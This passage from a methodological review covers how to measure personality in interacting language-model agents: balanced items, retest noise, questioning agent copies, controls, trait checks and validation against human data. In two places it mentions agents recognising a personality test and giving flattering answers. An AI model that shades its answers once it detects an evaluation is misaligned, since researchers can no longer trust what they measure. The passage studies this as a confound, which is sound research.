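| 8. Fix a separate behavioural criterion in advance | "The trait shows in conduct", when the researcher picked the one measure that fitted |
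| 9. Record model versions and settings | "The conditions differ", when the provider had changed the model |

### Before the simulation

What a study compares determines which differences between scores count as signal. In the ADHD study by Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, for example, self-reports differ clearly between personas but hardly at all between models. A researcher who has written down "this study compares personas" is less likely to report differences between models.

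Forward- and reverse-keyed items have to be balanced within each trait, because a questionnaire can have equal numbers of each overall and still be unbalanced on one trait. Balanced keying doesn't correct for every answering habit, and a respondent that tends to choose the ends of the response scale will look extreme however the items are keyed.

A condition can make agents' political opinions look more extreme simply by making them answer every scale more emphatically. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) includes an easy check for this. The study simulates social networks of 100 agents each, using a design called TraitMix that varies the agents' Big Five traits and measures how their opinions on topics such as gun control and immigration develop. The agents also rated a harmless statement about pizza toppings. If they were just answering more emphatically, their pizza ratings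 should spread out when their political opinions become more extreme. In the main model, Llama 3.1 8B, the two were unrelated (r = −0.06). In Qwen2.5 14B they correlated at 0.37, so Bin Tareaf doesn't trust that model's extremity scores.

To measure retest noise, the researcher questions two copies of the same saved agent and compares the difference between their scores with the difference random answers would give. The random difference shrinks as the scale gets longer, from an average of 1.13 points per trait with two items to about 0.5 with ten. A half-point change is therefore well below the random level on a two-item scale but about equal to it on a ten-item scale.

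Trait scores can be considerably noisy even when nothing happens to the agents. In SocCogEval, Zheng and colleagues twice tested 24 agents per scenario that received no brief and had no conversations. Only one agent in Greenfield and five in Riverton scored the same on all five traits both times. When the same agents proposed budgets at temperature zero, all three runs in a scenario gave identical answers, so they count as one observation.

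Whole simulations need a retest too. TraitMix happened to include three conditions with the same mix of personalities, each run separately. Their average opinion variance differed by at most 0.05, while raising the agents' agreeableness lowered it by almost 0.5.

In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on using language models as raters, Kishore (2026) recommends settling the prompt's content first, then varying only what shouldn't matter, such as the output format or the role the prompt gives the model. Two experts should confirm that the versions are equivalent before anyone collects data. Kishore suggests six to ten versions, because three or four give only a rough idea of how much the wording affects the scores. Item order also needs to be varied if the items share a prompt.

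### Questioning a copy

A questionnaire that stays in an agent's memory can change what the agent does next. Luo and Laban (2026) avoid this in *SPASM*, a system for generating conversations between agents with personas. Before a turn, their software makes a separate call to the model with the agent's persona instructions, the conversation so far and a question about the persona. The software stores the answer separately and adds neither the question nor the answer to the original conversation.

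This works because agents running on the same model differ only in text, which software can copy exactly. An agent with long-term memory also needs a copy of its memory database. Otherwise, if the software tracks when it last retrieved each record, a question could change which memories the agent uses next.

Luo and Laban use separate calls to ask the persona three open questions, about its values, how it copes with stress and what motivates it. They convert each answer into an embedding, and define drift as one minus its cosine similarity to the embedding of the answer given before the conversation. One question asks which values guide the persona's decisions "in this situation", so a good answer should change when the situation does, but the score would count that change as drift. The separate calls are a better idea than the score. A researcher could use them for a balanced questionnaire,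 and give each item to its own copy of the agent so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.

A question asked in a separate call can still bias the answer. TraitMix asked for opinions privately, outside the simulated network, but the prompt reminded each agent of its previous answer and of the average opinion in the posts it had seen. Bin Tareaf calls this "an influence operation inside the measurement instrument" and repeated ten conditions without the reminders. Opinions became more extreme, so the reminders had been pulling them towards the average. Even so, 29 of 36 effects kept their direction. Asking a copy of the agent also doesn't prevent flattering answers, because the copy can recognise a personality test as easily as the original can.

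### From matched controls to saved settings

TraitMix has neither a no-interaction control nor a solo-generation control. Its highly agreeable societies converged on one opinion, but in the study by Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues, Claude agents converged just as much without discussion. TraitMix can therefore show that the mix of personalities matters, but not how much of the convergence came from interaction. Simulations that put agents under pressure also need a condition without that pressure. *MicroVerse* plans one with plentiful resources or nothing to do, to test whether agents revise their identity descriptions just as quickly when their survival isn't at stake.

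TraitMix counts each society of 100 agents as one observation, except in one analysis where that would overstate the amount of independent evidence. To test whether the effect of openness depends on agreeableness, Bin Tareaf ran nine combinations of the two traits eight times each. Repeating a combination makes its average more precise but doesn't add new combinations, so the analysis uses the nine averages rather than the 72 runs. In the main model the interaction has p = 0.03, but it stays significant in only three of the nine analyses that each leave out one combination. Bin Tareaf therefore bases the finding on two other models that also showed it.

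The behavioural criterion has to be something the persona prompt doesn't already dictate. Fu (2026), in *"Hot-Blooded" vs. "Cold-Blooded"*, simulated four eight-year-old boys, three of them with different patterns of aggression, in 1,920 runs. One boy's prompt says that when something bad happens, his first thought is almost always that the other child did it on purpose. The study then codes whether a boy assumes hostile intent, among other indicators. Because every random seed used the same instruction, agreement across seeds shows only that the model follows it reliably, though Fu takes it as evidence that psychological parameters drive the behaviour. A harder test would use situations for which the prompt supplies no reaction.

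Fixing the criterion in advance means writing down the behaviour, how to measure it, the expected direction and the smallest difference that would matter. Researchers should also write down the rules for excluding a model, because someone who has seen the results can nearly always find a reason to leave one out.

Good records can be the only way to find out that a comparison has gone wrong. In one early SocCogEval comparison, labelled DeepSeek-V3, the agents that talked ran on a model the provider called "deepseek-chat", while those that didn't ran on "deepseek-v4-flash". Zheng and colleagues had not recorded the exact versions. Any difference between the two groups could be due to the model rather than to talking.

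The settings worth saving include how the software labels who said what when two agents share a transcript. With ordinary role labels, human annotators of the *SPASM* conversations found that an agent had taken over its partner's role in 9% to 82% of them, depending on the pair of models. They found no such cases when the software labelled every turn from the agent's own point of view, as its own or its partner's. A study that reports drift without describing these labels leaves out a likely cause. Bin Tareaf ran open models on a single graphics card, partly so that no provider could update them during the study.

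### Whether an assigned trait took effect

Studies that assign personalities also need to check that the agents adopted them. Otherwise, a researcher may conclude that agreeableness has no effect when the agents were never agreeable. TraitMix describes each trait in the persona prompt at one of nine levels, from "extremely low" to "extremely high". Before the simulations, the agents filled in a 120-item Big Five questionnaire. A model was used only if the rank correlation between assigned and measured levels was at least 0.60, and Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.93.

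A rank correlation tests only the order of the scores. Suppose agents with low, medium and high assigned agreeableness score 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2 out of 5. Their rank correlation is 1, but their scores are nearly the same. Llama 3.2 3B came close to this, with a correlation of 0.96 and a difference of only 0.71 points between its least and most agreeable agents. Bin Tareaf then also required scores at the highest and lowest levels to differ by at least one point.

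The table gives the results for agreeableness. The last column shows how far opinion variance differed between the nine combinations of openness and agreeableness, and so how strongly the simulated societies responded to the assigned traits:

| Model | Rank correlation | Highest minus lowest level | Decision | Range of opinion variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.96 | 0.71 | excluded | 0.09 |
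| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.48 | 1.21 | excluded | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.95 | 1.93 | admitted | 2.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.95 | 3.06 | admitted | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.95 | 2.17 | admitted | 1.28 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.95 | 1.84 | admitted | 0.45 |

Bin Tareaf added the one-point rule after seeing the results for Llama 3.2 3B. The rule excludes that model, which would otherwise have seemed to contradict a main finding. Bin Tareaf acknowledges both points, applies the rule to every model and publishes the excluded results. The exclusion is reasonable because the model's societies hardly responded to the traits.

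The questionnaire is much worse at predicting how strongly the other models respond. Qwen2.5 7B and 32B separated the levels of agreeableness about equally well, but the range of opinion variance was more than four times as large in the 7B model. Even the excluded Qwen2.5 3B responded more than the 32B model. The check can catch a persona that failed, but passing it is weak evidence of the size of any effect on behaviour. Bin Tareaf points out that a model can answer an extraversion questionnaire correctly just by reading its instructions.

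A check before the simulation also can't show that the trait lasts, so TraitMix scored the traits expressed in agents' public posts as well. But the scorer looked for words associated with each trait, and the persona prompts use similar words, so an agent could pass by repeating words from its instructions. Bin Tareaf considers the check close to circular and draws no conclusion from it.

Raters who haven't seen the personas could judge posts from the beginning, middle and end of a run, while copies of the agents answer the questionnaire at the same points. Rating all five traits, not just the assigned one, would be worthwhile. If agents told to be agreeable also seem less open, their behaviour can't be attributed to agreeableness alone.

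### How many runs and wordings

Generalizability theory, the subject of Kishore's tutorial, combines several kinds of noise in one calculation. It divides the variance of scores into parts with different sources, then predicts how reliable an average would be with more runs or more wordings. Suppose a researcher gives an extraversion questionnaire to agents with different personas and finds these (invented) variances:

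| Source of differences | One measurement | Divide by | Average over 5 runs and 4 wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 0.30 | – | 0.3000 |
| Run | 0.05 | 5 | 0.0100 |
| Wording | 0.10 | 4 | 0.0250 |
| Residual | 0.15 | 20 | 0.0075 |
| **Total** | **0.60** | | **0.3425** |

Reliability is the persona's share of the total. For one measurement it is 0.30 / 0.60, or 0.50. For the average it is 0.30 / 0.3425, or about 0.88.

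The runs and wordings are crossed, so the researcher uses all four wordings in each of the five runs. This is easy because four copies of an agent can each answer a different wording at the same moment. The residual is the variation that the other sources don't explain, including the random draw of words. It shrinks fastest because it is averaged over 20 separate measurements.

Twenty runs with a single wording would also give 20 measurements but would require 15 more simulations. Reliability would reach only 0.73, because the wording variance would stay at 0.10 however many runs there were. Kishore shows the same problem with artificial data, in which three models rate requests written by English learners. Repeated ratings with one model and one prompt agreed almost perfectly (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91 to 0.94), but a single rating had a reliability of only 0.74 once differences between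 prompts and models counted as error. Five repetitions raised it to 0.78, while four ratings spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88.

These calculations need variance estimates. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends getting them from a small pilot study that varies the factors expected to vary in real use. A pilot gives only rough estimates. With three models in Kishore's data, the estimated variance between models was 0.077, but its 95% interval ran from 0.020 to 4.136.

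Averaging ratings across prompts and models reduces noise, but it doesn't remove a bias that the ratings share. Kishore built a preference for longer texts into the artificial model ratings but not into the artificial human ratings. The average over four prompts and three models had a reliability of 0.93 and correlated at 0.88 with the human ratings, and neither figure revealed the bias. It showed up only when Kishore compared the gap between model and human ratings with text length.

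The same could happen in the personality example. Suppose that 0.20 of the 0.30 variance attributed to personas comes from some personas giving more flattering answers than others, and 0.10 comes from extraversion. The average still has a reliability of 0.88, but extraversion accounts for 0.10 / 0.3425, or 29%, of its variance. Adding runs and wordings would make the score more reliable, but it would still mostly measure how flattering each persona's answers are.

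### What each claim needs

A claim that a model tends to choose certain answers needs the fewest controls. Balanced items, varied wording and an exact model version matter most, and the study doesn't need conversation partners or behavioural tests. The researcher should state whether the claim covers only the models tested, because this affects reliability. In Kishore's data, the average over four prompts and three models has a reliability of 0.98 as a measure of how those three models answer, but 0.93 as a measure of how comparable models would answer. If the researcher calls the model "extraverted", the claim extends beyond the questionnaire and needs evidence from behaviour.

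To predict what an agent will do, the researcher has to test that agent with its persona and history, then observe it in a later or different situation. The score should also beat a simpler predictor. For example, an extraversion score might correlate at 0.6 with how often agents start conversations. If the extraversion level written in the persona prompt correlates just as strongly, and adding the score doesn't improve the prediction, the questionnaire was unnecessary. The prediction should hold in runs that the researcher didn't use to develop it. It should also hold with new partners, since an agent that cooperates well with its own copies may not do so in a mixed group.

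The hardest claim to support is that agents can stand in for people. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed 35 studies in which interacting language-model agents represent human behaviour, and argue in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* that validation is the central difficulty. Such simulations are agent-based models, in which social patterns emerge from the actions of many simulated individuals. Critics of older models complained that the agents were too simple and the models had too little connection to real data. Language models make the agents more lifelike, but Larooij and Törnberg expect them to make the connection to data harder to establish.

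Older agent-based models had so many adjustable parts that researchers could fit them to almost any data, and different rules could produce the same social pattern. A language model adds billions of parameters that nobody can interpret one by one. It may stereotype the groups it portrays, and its agents may recount events that never happened in the simulation. Its training data also includes descriptions of human societies, so a simulated network may reproduce a famous pattern of human behaviour from those descriptions, without the process that produces it in people.

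Many of the reviewed studies relied on judgments of whether the agents were believable, which is weak evidence because language models produce plausible text whether or not the social process behind it is right. Larooij and Törnberg ask instead for operational validity, meaning that a simulation's output is accurate enough for its intended purpose. OASIS, one of the reviewed simulations, reproduced the human tendency to follow an early like or dislike on a comment, but its agents did so more strongly than people. The simulation may be accurate enough to illustrate herd behaviour, but not to forecast how many people will follow.

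Researchers can measure randomness with repeated runs and keep an open model unchanged, but knowledge from the training data is harder to rule out. Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem in *Imperfectly Imperfect* by including two new tests for which no human answers had been public before the models' training data ended. They gave these and several established tests to 473 adults and to agents whose personas were based on the human data, using four models.

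The agents reproduced human distributions fairly well on trait questionnaires but not on reasoning tests, which contain trick questions such as how much dirt there is in a hole of a given size. Every Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent answered every question correctly, even when its persona described someone who rarely stops to think. On one established test, Claude Sonnet 5 agents gave the tempting wrong answer as often as people did, 33.3% of the time. But only 20% of them got two or three of the four questions right, compared with 73% of people. Half got all four right, and most of the others got one or none. Comparing only the averages would have made this population look realistic.

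The agents' decisions were also less varied than people's. In two written scenarios, one about a restaurant booking and one about a medicine, each simulated population showed 8 to 11 of 15 coded behaviours at least 20 percentage points more often than people did. Consulting official guidance was one of them. The agents answered separately, so the study doesn't show whether interaction would widen or narrow these gaps.

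In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue for careful use of simulations. They define the goal as "accurate and verifiable data" that researchers can use as if it came from human participants. They consider the obstacles tractable and think simulations can already help with pilot and exploratory studies. A wrong result in a pilot does little harm because the researchers go on to test the idea with people. Anthis and colleagues also treat whether such simulations could work and whether anyone should build them as separate questions.

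The two papers agree that a simulation has to be checked against human data. They differ mainly in how much they expect from such checks. A simulation that matches people in ten known experiments may still be wrong about an eleventh, and it is most useful where nobody has human data yet. To use it there, researchers need evidence that its accuracy carries over to new situations, for example correct predictions of the results of human studies, made before the studies take place.

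### Controls in the main studies

No study discussed so far uses the whole protocol, partly because the studies were designed to answer different questions. The right-hand column lists what each study would still need to support a claim about personality in interacting agents.

| Study | Controls used | Still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Serapio-García and colleagues | near-balanced main questionnaire, varied prompts, each item in a fresh prompt, writing task | behaviour that the prompt doesn't describe, interaction |
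| Tosato and colleagues | 250 item orders, 100 rewordings, tests with and without earlier answers | separate behaviour, interaction |
| Meyer and colleagues | near-balanced items, ten ways of presenting them, human comparison | agents with personas, tests after conversations |
| Han and colleagues | four behavioural tasks, varied settings, assigned personas | tasks that match the personas, interaction |
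| Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues | no-persona condition, three persona wordings, outside raters | solo-generation control, ratings of real people |
| Zheng and colleagues | balanced items, questions kept out of memory, no-interaction and solo-generation controls, analysis by run | varied wording, a longer questionnaire, clearer behavioural evidence |
| Luo and Laban | separate calls for questions, baseline before the conversation | validated questionnaire, solo-generation control |
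| Bin Tareaf | questionnaire check for each model, neutral topic, analysis by run or combination, several models | no-interaction and solo-generation controls, independent ratings of posts |
| Weatherhead and colleagues | human sample, new tests, reasoning and decisions as well as self-reports | repeated runs of each condition, interaction |
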